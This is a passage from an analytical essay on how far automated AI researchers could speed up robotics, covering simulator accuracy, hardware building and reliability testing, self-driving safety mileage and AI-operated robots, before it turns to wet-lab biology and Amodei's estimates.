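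Video models also reproduce chance poorly. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz et al., 2026) tested six leading video models on scenes with known odds, such as rolling a die or dropping a ball through rows of pegs. Each model made 32 videos of each scene. In 28 of the 44 testable combinations of model and scene, the results clearly differed from the correct odds, usually because the model kept producing the same few outcomes. Google's Veo 3.1, for example, rolled the same number on the die every time.

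These were general video models, and none of the scenes involved a robot, but the same fault would invalidate a measurement of a robot policy's reliability. If a model always showed the most likely outcome, policies with real success rates of 60% and 95% could both appear to succeed every time. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that such models can miss the rare failures that safety tests are meant to find.

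A simulator reproduces wear and unexpected faults only if someone has built them in or its training data contain them. A simulated gripper is new in every trial unless someone models its wear, which requires measurements of worn grippers. A simulator without a model of motor temperature would not have shown the overheating in AutoEval's long tests.

Real data can correct some of these errors. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, distinguishes wrong parameters, which calibration can fix, from wrong structure, which it can't. If a simulator has the wrong friction for a rubber fingertip, a researcher can adjust the value until simulated grasps match real ones. But if the simulator models the fingertip as rigid, no friction value will make it bend. A wrong friction value may compensate for the missing bend in the calibration trials, then fail with a heavier object or a faster movement. The researcher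 can discover this only by testing outside the calibration conditions.

In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot. In one project that did, programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. In another, agents solved 10 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those solutions also worked in reality. In a robotic endoscopy project, replaying recorded data had appeared to support a new controller, but all 16 physical attempts to insert the endoscope ended in an emergency stop. After a coding agent received human-labeled results of physical attempts, successful insertions rose from 2 to 17 of 21 over four versions of the policy.

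The success checks in simulators can contain mistakes. Li and colleagues cite an audit of seven simulated benchmarks that found 22 bugs, including a check that counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. After the auditors made corrections, one method's score on part of a benchmark rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, which moved it from last place to first.

### Whether automated researchers could remove the limit

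Much of the work of building a simulator is programming, which automated researchers should be good at. SimEX's agent already assembles a scene from a photograph and corrects it after each real trial, and the corrections carry over to later tests. *Physical AI* describes a method called VLAW, which uses real trials to improve a video world model and then trains the policy on trials generated by that model. VLAW raised the success rate on a real robot by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. It also did better than training the policy directly on the successful real trials, so using the world model made the same data more useful.

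Screening can save many trials even if the simulator is mediocre. In the earlier example, physically testing 1,000 candidate changes, 20 of them real improvements, would take 60,000 robot-hours. Suppose a simulator lets through 80% of the real improvements and 10% of the useless changes. That would leave 114 candidates to test physically, which would take about 6,800 robot-hours. The researcher would lose four of the 20 improvements but finish the first round on one arm in less than ten months instead of almost seven years. The physical trials would catch most of the useless changes that the simulator let through.

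The more an agent searches in simulation, the more likely it is to find changes that work only there. Running more simulated trials doesn't solve this, because the simulator's errors are the same in every trial. An agent may also make a simulator easier to use without making it more realistic. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes an agent that ran more than 70 simulated experiments on a four-legged robot. Many of the runs froze, and the agent eventually traced much of the problem to terrain with boxes and stairs. After it switched to smoother terrain, more of the runs finished, though some still froze. But the simulation no longer tested whether the robot could climb stairs.

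To remove the limit on measurement, a simulator would have to be far better than those researchers have tested this way. Cutting physical trials to a tenth requires a correlation of about 0.95 between paired outcomes, and cutting them to a hundredth requires about 0.995. SureSim's best correlation on real robots was 0.72. Researchers also need real trials to measure the correlation. With 60 pairs, if the measured correlation is 0.8, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.69 to 0.88, so the share of physical trials still needed could be anywhere from 53% to 23%. Researchers would have to measure the correlation again whenever the policy started to behave in new ways, because it might have changed.

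Automated researchers therefore seem likely to reduce the physical trials needed to find a good change much more than those needed to confirm a small one. A simulator only has to be right more often than chance to be useful for screening, but it has to predict nearly every outcome to allow precise measurement. Hardware changes are even harder to test in simulation, because a researcher can simulate a new gripper before it exists but can't run any paired trials until someone has built it.

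## Building, repairing and field-testing hardware

After a laboratory builds a new gripper, it has to test how long the gripper lasts and how the robot behaves outside the laboratory, where the most serious faults may appear only once in millions of hours. Building the gripper takes hours or weeks, wear testing takes months, and gathering field evidence can take years. Adding researchers or robots shortens these stages by very different amounts.

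### Building what an agent designs

In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents design small robots, which people then built and tested. The agents chose from a stock of about 3,000 snap-together parts, including beams, gears, wheels and motors. Each robot had to cross one of ten obstacles, such as a wall, a gap or a rope, and each obstacle had three levels of difficulty. The robots couldn't react to what they met, so the agents also wrote programs that ran the motors on a fixed schedule.

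An agent could run up to 30 simulations for each task. If none of its designs passed, it got 30 more simulations and could add a 3D-printed part of its own design. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then built the designs that passed and tested each one up to three times on a physical copy of the course.

The first simulator relied on public data about the parts. Fifteen designs passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tires slipped, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of contact. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the four AI models in the study, then corrected the simulator by requesting simple bench tests, such as hanging bricks from a joint until it gave way, and by comparing videos of real runs with simulations. One type of pin resisted less than a fifth of the twisting force assumed in the simulator. Building and testing the 26 robots for this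 stage took about 27 hours.

With the corrected simulator, 66% of the new designs that passed in simulation also crossed the real course. The share fell from 77% at the easiest level to 42% at the hardest. After each failure at the two easier levels, the agent studied the video and redesigned its robot. In one case, Opus 5.5 noticed that the robot's spoked wheels were spinning against a ridge. It lowered the friction in its simulator until the simulated robot failed the same way, then replaced the wheels with rotating legs. One round of redesign cut failures at the two easier levels from 18 to 5, raising the success rate from 73% to 93%.

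The standard for passing was low, though. A robot had to cross only once in three tries, and each redesigned robot faced the same obstacle that had stopped its predecessor. Nehme and colleagues also didn't measure how much the agents' corrections to the simulator helped, compared with just seeing what had gone wrong.

Each robot took an estimated 43 seconds per piece to assemble, plus half an hour for repairs, resets and filming. The median passing design had 114 pieces, so it took almost two hours. Nineteen of the study's 135 robots had printed parts, which took longer, averaging about five and a half hours of printing per robot. In total, the 135 robots took about 240 hours of human work and 106 hours of printing.

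The agents' work took about as long as building the hardware. They ran for about 253 hours on 120 crossing tasks, or roughly two hours per task. According to the time formula, agents that worked instantly could make the cycle about twice as fast, but only about 30% faster for robots with printed parts.

More builders would also have sped up work on the first 87 designs, which took about 156 hours to build and test. None depended on another, so twenty people could have finished them in a day. But nobody could start on a redesign until the original robot had failed.

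Better automated researchers could avoid some of the building. Two conventional search programs, given as many simulations as the agents, solved none of the tasks. Opus 5.5, which had the highest overall score, passed with its first idea in 57% of its runs, and trying more ideas didn't predict success for any of the agents. The quality of the first idea seems to have mattered more than the number of ideas, which suggests that better automated researchers would help more than a larger number of them.

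Better designs could also be quicker to build. For the same task, the median passing design had 2.6 times as many pieces as the one with the fewest, because no task rewarded an agent for making a robot easy to assemble. Cutting a design from 114 pieces to 44 would reduce assembly time from about 80 minutes to about 30. Designs with fewer pieces also tended to do better on the real course.

### Parts that someone has to order or invent

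RoboBuilder's agents never had to wait for a delivery, because the laboratory already had every part except the printed ones. If each version of a new robot hand needed a custom motor that took six weeks to arrive, and assembly and testing took another five days, five successive versions would take almost eight months. Nearly 90% of that time would be spent waiting for motors.

Faster researchers or more robots would not make the motors arrive sooner. The laboratory could order several versions at once if it can guess which ones it will need, or it could buy the equipment to make motors itself. It could also have its automated researchers design the hand around motors in stock, as RoboBuilder's agents had to do.

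Some parts, such as robotic hands as strong as human ones, don't exist yet. An average man can lift about 20 kg with each hand, according to a comparison quoted in Inference Magazine, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kg and the Shadow dexterous hand only 4 kg. Such hands are hard to improve because electric motors produce little torque for their size and become less efficient as they shrink, until most of the power turns into heat.

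Work in the robot dexterity program run by ARIA, the British funding agency, suggests that touch sensors are among the parts that need new materials. One group has made a material that conducts more electricity the harder it is pressed, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature sensors in an artificial skin. A second group locates a force from voltage changes in a conducting material, and a third group measures changes in magnetic fields.

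Other groups are working on artificial muscles. One has layered liquid droplets between electrodes so that the stack squeezes together when a current flows, a design that might suit finger joints. Another is developing a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle but so far needs a very high voltage. Three more projects aim to reduce the number of gearboxes, for example by arranging magnets to control rotation or by using clutches to share one gearbox among several joints.

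The magnets and clutches are mostly design problems, so a good simulator might settle many of them. New materials are harder, because a simulator needs measurements of a material to predict how it will behave. Inference Magazine expects AI to be very useful for finding promising materials, but argues that making prototypes would then become the limit.

### Showing that a robot lasts

Once the new hand works, the laboratory has to find out how often it breaks. Engineers often measure this by the mean time between failures, M. If a failure is equally likely in every hour, however old the robot is, the chance of getting through T robot-hours without one is e^(−T/M). To show with confidence C that the mean time is at least M, the laboratory therefore needs this many robot-hours without a failure:

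T = −ln(1 − C) × M

At 90% confidence, −ln(1 − C) is 2.3, so showing a mean of 10,000 hours takes about 23,000 robot-hours. At 95% it is 3, which gives the rule of three. One robot would have to run nonstop for 2.6 years, but 100 robots would need 230 hours each, or less than ten days. Under this assumption, adding robots shortens the test in proportion.

A robot has to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its mean time between failures exactly meets the target of 10,000 hours, it has a 10% chance of completing the test without a failure. At 100,000 hours, the chance is still only 79%. A test that allows one failure takes about 39,000 robot-hours.

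The formula fails for parts that age. For example, a wrist cable that bends with every movement might break after about 5,000 hours. A hundred new robots with this cable would all pass the 230-hour test, accumulating 23,000 hours between them, but none would get near 5,000 hours. All of their wrists would fail in the seventh month of continuous use.

Engineers can do somewhat better if they already know how failures increase with age. They often use the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a part survives to age t is e^(−(t/L)^k). L is the age by which 63% of parts have failed. When k is 1, failures are random and L is the mean time between them. When k is 3, the failure rate rises with the square of the part's age. If n robots run without a failure, each one needs this many hours:

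t = L × (−ln(1 − C)/n)^(1/k)

The table shows how long the test takes when L is 10,000 hours and C is 90%.

| Robots | Random failures (k = 1) | Wear (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 | 3 months | 8 months |
| 100 | 10 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 8 weeks |

Testing 1,000 robots instead of 100 shortens the test tenfold for random failures but only about twofold for wear. The shorter test also depends more on k, which engineers can learn only by letting similar parts wear out.

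### Making parts age faster

In accelerated life testing, engineers wear a part out faster than normal use would. The simplest way is to remove the idle time. The rubber fingertip from earlier examples had to survive a month of use. If the arm grasps something every 90 seconds, that is 28,800 grasps, and a bench machine that squeezes the fingertip every three seconds could do them in a day. The chain of month-long fingertip tests would then take days instead of months, without more robots.

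A day-long test that squeezes a rubber fingertip every three seconds is valid only if the damage comes from the number of grasps. Rubber also hardens with age, which takes longer than a day, and such frequent squeezing may heat the fingertip until it tears in a way it never would on the robot.

For parts that age chemically, such as adhesives, engineers can raise the temperature. The Arrhenius equation predicts how many times faster the part will age:

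F = e^[11,600 × E × (1/K1 − 1/K2)]

K1 and K2 are the normal and test temperatures in kelvins, and E, in electronvolts, measures how strongly heat speeds up the reaction. If a part normally runs at 40 °C and E is 0.7, testing it at 85 °C speeds up aging about 26 times, so eight days in an oven equal about 5,000 hours of normal use. But if E is 0.5, the factor is only about 10, and eight days equal fewer than 2,000 hours. Measuring E requires testing parts until they fail at several temperatures.

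Heat can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use, for example by softening a plastic gear. A complete robot is even harder to test with heat, because its rubber, cables, grease and batteries age at different rates, and a temperature that usefully speeds up aging in one part may destroy another. Engineers can test the parts separately, but they may miss problems that arise between parts, such as a warm motor drying out the grease in the joint beside it.

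Automated researchers could help a lot by designing better bench machines, modeling how each part wears and looking for early signs of failure, such as a motor that draws slightly more current each week. More robots would help mainly with random failures. But neither more researchers nor more robots can shorten the 5,000 hours a new kind of part must run before the predictions can be checked against its actual wear at that age.

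### A humanoid on an assembly line

*F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, by the American humanoid robot maker Figure, gives some durability data from a working factory. The company's second model, Figure 02, worked at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, over 11 months. It took sheet-metal parts from racks and placed them on a welding fixture with a tolerance of 5 mm. The robot ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

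Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" and names the forearm as the most common point of failure, but does not say how many failures occurred. Even 1,250 hours without a failure would show with 90% confidence only that the mean time between failures was above about 540 hours, or 54 of the robot's ten-hour shifts.

Figure aimed to load parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles each shift, with no human interventions. Assembly Magazine, a trade publication, notes that the company didn't share how well the robots met these goals. At three parts per cycle, the published totals work out to roughly one cycle every 150 seconds, compared with the required 84 seconds. The robot may have spent part of that time waiting for the assembly line, so its own cycle time may be shorter.

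The forearm of the Figure 02 robot had to fit three directions of movement into a tight space that was hard to cool. A circuit board in the forearm passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors, through cables that moved with the wrist. Figure removed the board and the moving cables in its next model, Figure 03, where each wrist motor's controller communicates directly with the main computer.

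An AI system might have designed that change in a day, but Figure would still have had to make the new forearms, and it will need many more hours of use to learn whether they last longer. The durability results may not be directly comparable, because the new model will be used for a different job. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*, a BMW executive says the plant will use Figure 03 to put parts in order for the assembly line.

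Ten robots working ten-hour shifts could have accumulated 1,250 hours in two and a half weeks and exposed random faults sooner. But each would have run for only 125 hours, perhaps too few for wear to appear in the forearm.

A larger fleet also needs more people to repair it. Suppose 100 robots run around the clock, each breaks down once every 100 hours, and a repair takes four hours. The fleet would have about 23 breakdowns a day, which would occupy about a dozen technicians working eight-hour shifts. Doubling the time between failures would roughly halve this work, so early improvements in reliability also reduce the labor needed for later testing.

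### How far a car must drive to prove it is safe

Self-driving cars are robots with far more field experience than humanoids. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles these cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. They note that engineers can test a car part, such as an airbag, in a laboratory because its working conditions are easy to define and recreate. Traffic is much harder to recreate, so developers also need to test on the road.

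In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. Using essentially the same formula as for robot-hours, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years. Showing that the fleet is *better* than human drivers usually takes far longer.

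| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no deaths or injuries during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

The second row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles to detect, or nearly 10,000 years with 100 cars. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

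Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers of self-driving cars "cannot drive their way to safety" before selling them, and would have to supplement road tests with simulation and other methods. Google's test fleet, the best known at the time, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode since 2009.

The result depends heavily on fleet size, though. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, questions the calculation's assumption of only 100 cars. Measuring a death rate as low as that of human drivers to within 20% requires 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take 100 cars 400 years. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day for 250 days a year, would take 14 years.

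The safer self-driving cars are, the fewer miles of driving it takes to show that they are safer than human drivers. If a fleet had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, showing this would take 11 billion miles. If it had 80% fewer, about 580 million miles would be enough.

### What Waymo's fleet changed

Google's project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By February 2023, about 14 years after testing began, Waymo's cars had driven their first million miles without a human driver, with or without passengers (Waymo, 2023). The total then grew much faster, passing 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and reaching 271.3 million by the end of June, according to Waymo's safety data.

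That is about 4 million miles a week, more than nine times what RAND's 100 hypothetical cars would drive. At this pace, Waymo covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf (2026) puts the current fleet at roughly 4,000 cars and cites a report, based on unnamed sources, that the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027.

Waymo compares its crashes on surface streets, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the about 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. It had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, after adjusting for crashes that human drivers don't report. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses crash reports that the company has to file with federal regulators, and peer-reviewed papers describe the method.

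Waymo still can't show a reduction in deaths alone. It says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result, and for now it counts deaths together with serious injuries. Driving 275 million miles may not be enough, because that figure assumes the fleet has no deaths and uses the national death rate rather than the rate on the streets where Waymo drives.

Some evidence also depends on where and when the cars drive. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the results show little about driving in winter. Waymo could send cars to a colder city, but it would still have to wait for winter to test them in snow.

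### Testing an improvement in the field

A researcher would usually want to know whether a new software version is safer than the last one. Waymo's total doesn't show this, because it combines miles driven with many software and hardware versions. The company says that separating the miles by version would leave too few for each.

Suppose the old version has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is Waymo's current average, and a new version has 20% fewer. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 530 million miles per version. If the two versions shared 4 million miles a week, the comparison would take five years. A fleet five times as large would need one year, by which time Waymo would probably have replaced both versions. If the new version instead halved the crash rate, detecting the difference would take the current fleet about eight months.

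Waymo therefore decides whether to release new software by testing it against a set of safety criteria, then uses the crash record to check whether that process works. In one study, Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

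More automated researchers could improve such simulations and find warning signs that occur more often than injuries. More cars would speed up the final check on the road, but someone would first have to build them and make them safe enough to drive among other people. Waymo also had an advantage over a robotics laboratory because passengers help pay for the miles its cars drive.

Makers of humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. To show with 95% confidence that a household robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, a company would need three million hours of operation without a serious injury. That is 2,400 times as many hours as Figure 02 ran at BMW. A thousand robots each working 2,000 hours a year would take a year and a half to reach that total, and the company would have to put them in a thousand homes before it knew whether they were that safe.

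## Whether general AI could operate existing robots without this research

Robotics laboratories run many of their trials to train a policy for one task or to compare policies for it. A person operating a robot by remote control doesn't need these trials, and soon learns by watching the robot and adjusting the controls. In the first comment under Inference Magazine's article, a reader argues that a sufficiently capable AI could do the same. The reader says that people get good at using an unfamiliar robot after "hours not years of practice", and that if AI systems weren't substantially better at it than people, there would not have been a true intelligence explosion.

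A commenter in the forum thread *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?* makes this argument more fully. If a cheap program could operate a robot just as well as an ordinary person with the same sensors and hours of practice, the commenter argues, making such robots would immediately become very profitable, and there would be billions of them within a few years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a very similar case under his own name on the Spectech Newsletter, and he probably wrote both comments. He suggests judging hardware costs by the price of remote-controlled robots, because makers of autonomous robots have to spread the cost of their algorithms over few sales.

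The argument has three premises: existing robots are good enough for valuable work, remote operation shows this, and general intelligence carries over to controlling a body.

### What remote operation proves about hardware

If someone can use a robot's controls to fold a sheet, the robot's motors and grippers are good enough for that task. Awkward controls can only make the hardware look less capable than it is, so a better operator should be able to do at least as much with the same robot.

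People have operated robots this way in some fairly demanding settings. Optimus humanoids served drinks and mingled with guests at a Tesla event in 2024, and the blog post *Teleoperation is Always the Butt of the Joke* describes how admiration turned to mockery when it came out that people were controlling them. Sanctuary AI says in *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* that a person operates its robots in most videos in one of its series. The reader who commented on the Inference Magazine article remembers a video, probably at least ten years old, of a remote-controlled robot folding sheets and clearing a table. But a party or a promotional video doesn't show how often the robot fails, or how much longer it takes than a person working by hand.

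An AI operator could be useful at many jobs even if it were slow. A robot working around the clock at a third of a person's pace does as much in a day as one person does in an eight-hour shift.

Few businesses use remote-controlled robots, which is odd if existing robots are so capable. This is partly because the business has to pay for the operator as well as the robot. Others in the forum thread argue that people are cheaper than robots for many jobs, and that affordable robots are slow, fragile and need a lot of maintenance. A free AI operator would remove the cost of the operator's wage but not the cost of repairs. One commenter replies that better software would also allow cheaper hardware, since some of the expensive sensors and special grippers make up for poor control.

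Remote operation is also a less direct test than it seems, because a human operator can usually see the scene directly, while an AI system has only the robot's cameras. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which reports the GPT-6 Astra robot trials mentioned at the beginning, describes the model trying to put a flower in a vase with a single arm. The mouth of the vase was out of view of the gripper's camera, and the model dropped the flower beside it. On a robot with two arms, the model moved the free arm until its camera had a view of the vase, then put the flower in. An extra camera, which is much easier to supply than a better hand, might have solved the problem for the single arm too.

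Touch is harder to add. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicts that training won't make today's humanoids dexterous. The interviewer in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* says part of his argument is that the robots lack touch sensors that could provide the training data. The newsletter post *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* answers that everyone in the field knows this, and that Figure's latest humanoid has touch sensors in its hands. Brooks's argument is about learning, so it doesn't rule out an AI that works by sight, as remote operators often do. But picking up something fragile takes just the right force, and a person or AI that can't feel the grip has to judge the force from images.

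### Tests of general models as operators

The GPT-6 Astra team tested the model on eight robots without giving it demonstrations of the tasks. People described each robot's controls and limits to the model and sometimes advised it on where to grasp. A person also judged whether each trial had succeeded. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | Successes | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking two blocks in a box | 6 of 6 | 7–11 minutes |
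| Nesting containers in a bowl | 3 of 3 | 15–24 minutes |
| Folding a garment, on one of the arms | 2 of 4 | 10–15 minutes |
| Plugging a plug into a socket, on three arms | 0 of 11 | 7–37 minutes |
| Driving to an object, a door or a person | 9 of 23 | up to 8 minutes |
| Picking up a soft toy with a humanoid and dropping it again | 2 of 3 | 75 and 88 minutes (the two successes) |

The team counts 17 successes in 18 trials of simple picking and placing, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 73% to nearly 100%. The total appears to include three grasps with a many-jointed hand that used grasping code written by a person. When the model had to write that code itself, it failed all three times. A two-armed robot succeeded in all 14 runs across 12 tasks, including folding a T-shirt, but the team presents these runs as demonstrations, so they don't give a success rate.

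The model failed to insert the plug eleven times in a row, so its success rate is unlikely to be above about 24%. On one arm, it gripped the plug without checking whether that grip would allow insertion. On another, the cameras barely showed the pins and the socket. A first miss often pushed the plug against the socket and triggered a protective stop. Testing a person with the same arm, cameras and controls could show how much of the failure is due to the model. If the person also failed, a more intelligent AI might not help much.

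Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Show-Harness*, got good results on some delicate tasks by simplifying the controls. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model from Google, chose from a short list of moves, such as a small step to the left or closing the gripper, and kept checking new camera images. Without training on the robot, it succeeded in 89 of 100 trials of moving objects onto a plate or into a bowl. A specialized robot policy, π0.5, succeeded in 39 after training on demonstrations that included some of the same objects. On block stacking and peg insertion, Gemini's success rate rose from 60% to 82% when Chen and colleagues shortened each step from 2 cm to 1 cm.

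Stronger general models usually did better with these controls, which supports the idea that general intelligence carries over to operating robots. But giving a model more time to think mostly reduced unnecessary moves and hardly raised its success rate. The models planned well, and most of their errors came in the last stage of grasping or placing an object.

*Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports a similar weakness in more than 470,000 simulated trials. General models were poor at predicting where the gripper should go in three dimensions, even with extended reasoning, while specialized policies moved precisely but failed when conditions changed. The GPT-6 Astra team tested a combination of the two on 42 simulated tasks. A specialized policy alone succeeded 7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra alone 16%. When the policy proposed movements and GPT-6 Astra corrected them, the rate rose to 26%,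 or 54% if GPT-6 Astra had also studied demonstrations. If later models still need a specialized policy, someone will still have to train it.

Remote operation also relies on earlier robotics research. When GPT-6 Astra walked the humanoid up to a table, it chose only which direction to walk and for how long, and the manufacturer's software moved the legs. A new kind of robot would need similar software, or an AI fast enough to balance the robot itself.

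### How much practice an operator needs

*The AI industrial explosion, part 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI will take over machine operation, but that it will learn most machines much as a person does, becoming "passable within a few hours and proficient within months". Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. Fifty robots could collect that much experience in ten hours, and every copy of the AI could use it. But attempts that build on earlier ones would still have to happen one after another.

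How much practice current models need depends heavily on the information they start with. Chen and colleagues replaced the names of Gemini's moves with arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn what each one did by trying it. Gemini guessed 23% of the meanings correctly and completed one task in 20. When given a written explanation of the symbols, it did almost as well as with the original names. GPT-6 Astra did better at learning how one of its robots, a wheeled machine with two arms, worked. It read the manufacturer's documentation, tested the sensors and controllers without moving the robot, and wrote its own guide, noting where the documentation was wrong.

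A few examples of a task can help a general model a great deal. In *HITCH*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a general model on recordings of a humanoid doing other tasks. In a simulated test, the model succeeded in 51% of its attempts without examples of the tasks and 95% with five examples per task. SimEX's agent also managed with five physical trials per task, after hours of simulated practice.

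More attempts help in simulation, where failure does no physical damage. Allowing GPT-6 Astra ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success rate on the 42 simulated tasks. The team couldn't give it that many steps on real robots, because dropped objects, protective stops and hot motors ended the attempts. In one case, a finger joint stalled under load until the hand reached 62 °C.

### Which research would still be necessary

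A general AI that operated robots as well as a skilled person would make much of the work in robot learning unnecessary. Laboratories would no longer have to collect hundreds of demonstrations and train a separate policy for each task, or run 900 trials of each version to detect a 5-point improvement.

The AI would still have to become fast enough. The simulated tasks allowed between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, while GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. It would have to compute roughly 40 to 400 times faster to take no longer than the movement. Some jobs would fail with such a long delay. In a simulated kitchen where time kept running, the model correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg, but did so about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and the egg burned.

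Faster computers would remove only part of the delay. The model's computation took up 90% of each humanoid run, but even without it, the two successful toy pickups would have taken between seven and nine minutes. In one of them, the arms stalled or ran out of time on all 26 movements the model commanded.

Better hands, touch sensors and more durable parts would still require physical development, because no operator can get touch data from a robot that lacks touch sensors. Some hardware is improving anyway. The springy actuators that made learned walking practical have become cheaper and easier to get over the past decade, according to Quanta Magazine.

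Buyers would also want evidence of reliability, whatever controlled the robot. Showing a success rate above 99% takes 299 straight successes. At nine minutes per trial, about what GPT-6 Astra needed to stack blocks, this would take one robot 45 hours. At the humanoid's pace of 80 minutes per trial, it would take more than 16 days. A new version of the AI could behave differently and might need to be tested again, though a single test could cover every robot of the same type that ran the same version.

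In response to the article, Dynomight argued that robots would at first be too few and too limited, which also applies to the remote-operation argument. Going from a few million suitable robots to a few billion takes about ten doublings, or about ten years at Forethought's initial estimate of one doubling a year. Having billions of robots within a few years would therefore require much faster growth.

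A laboratory needs only a few robots, so it could use an AI operator long before the economy had billions of robots. GPT-6 Astra already does well at tasks like putting a mug back on the table between trials, but it takes seven minutes or more per attempt, so the reset would take several times as long as the trial.

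## The same argument about wet-lab biology

Wet-lab biologists work with living cells, animals and chemicals. Thinking faster doesn't make living things respond sooner, as Kelly argued about aging cells. Biologists therefore often have to wait, like researchers running the rubber fingertip test.

Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, estimates that growing bacteria or other cells, or waiting for a chemical reaction, can take days or weeks. Animal experiments can take months or more, and human experiments often take years, or decades if the researchers are studying long-term health. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that for some diseases the mice must then grow old before producing a first useful result.

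Researchers usually have to test a new drug in cells first, then in animals if it works in cells, and then in people if it seems safe in animals. The first human trials test safety in a small group, the next test for signs of benefit, and the last compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group.

The sample-size formula for robot policies also applies to clinical trials. Suppose a cancer drug raises one-year survival from 50% to 55%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting this would need about 1,560 patients in each group. If the drug raised survival to 90%, about 17 in each group would be enough. Recruiting for the second trial would be much quicker, but measuring one-year survival would still take a year after the last patient joined.

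### Amodei's middle position

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He expects the effect of such systems to fall somewhere between transforming the world within days and adding very little. To estimate it, he considers the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when other things are scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. In biology, fast experiments and clear data are scarce, and the body's complexity makes both harder to get.

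Even so, Amodei predicts that AI could produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He assumes the AI does everything a biologist does, including inventing new methods and directing experiments through robots or human assistants. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology. Most of these are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could happen at least ten times as often. He also thinks most of them don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

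The tenfold increase is the most important of these claims. Amodei argues that skill must matter a great deal, because the same few people often make several major discoveries, often with modest funding. He also argues that many discoveries came later than they had to. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang et al., 2025) gives a similar example from medicine. Scientists understood how the cancer drug dabrafenib worked by 2010, but learned only ten years later, by screening many drugs, that it can protect hearing, even though this effect follows directly from what they already knew.

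These examples are weaker than they look, because a connection is easier to see once someone has shown it is real. An AI reading the same papers in 2010 might have found a hundred equally plausible connections, most of them false. Experiments also account for part of the CRISPR delay, since biologists first had to find out what the system did in bacteria.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. Both would make progress at least 100 times as fast, but latency makes the second harder. If it takes a year to develop a drug and test it on people, ten years leave room for ten rounds, each of which can build on the last. With only one round in a single year, nearly everything would have to work the first time.

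Amodei considers a year per drug realistic because he blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. But the virus was also spreading quickly, so participants in the vaccine trials caught it within months, an advantage that a drug against aging doesn't have. He concedes that even if biologists doubled the human lifespan within the decade, they might not know it by then. He hopes that AI will help develop cell and animal tests that predict human results better, so that fewer trials fail.

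A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* finds this too cautious, objecting that Amodei gives no reason for AI to stop at roughly the level of the best humans. Amodei addresses this in a footnote to the essay, where he says that AI will probably help build smarter AI, but that the slow parts of science will limit how much this helps.

### Where Blekhman disagrees

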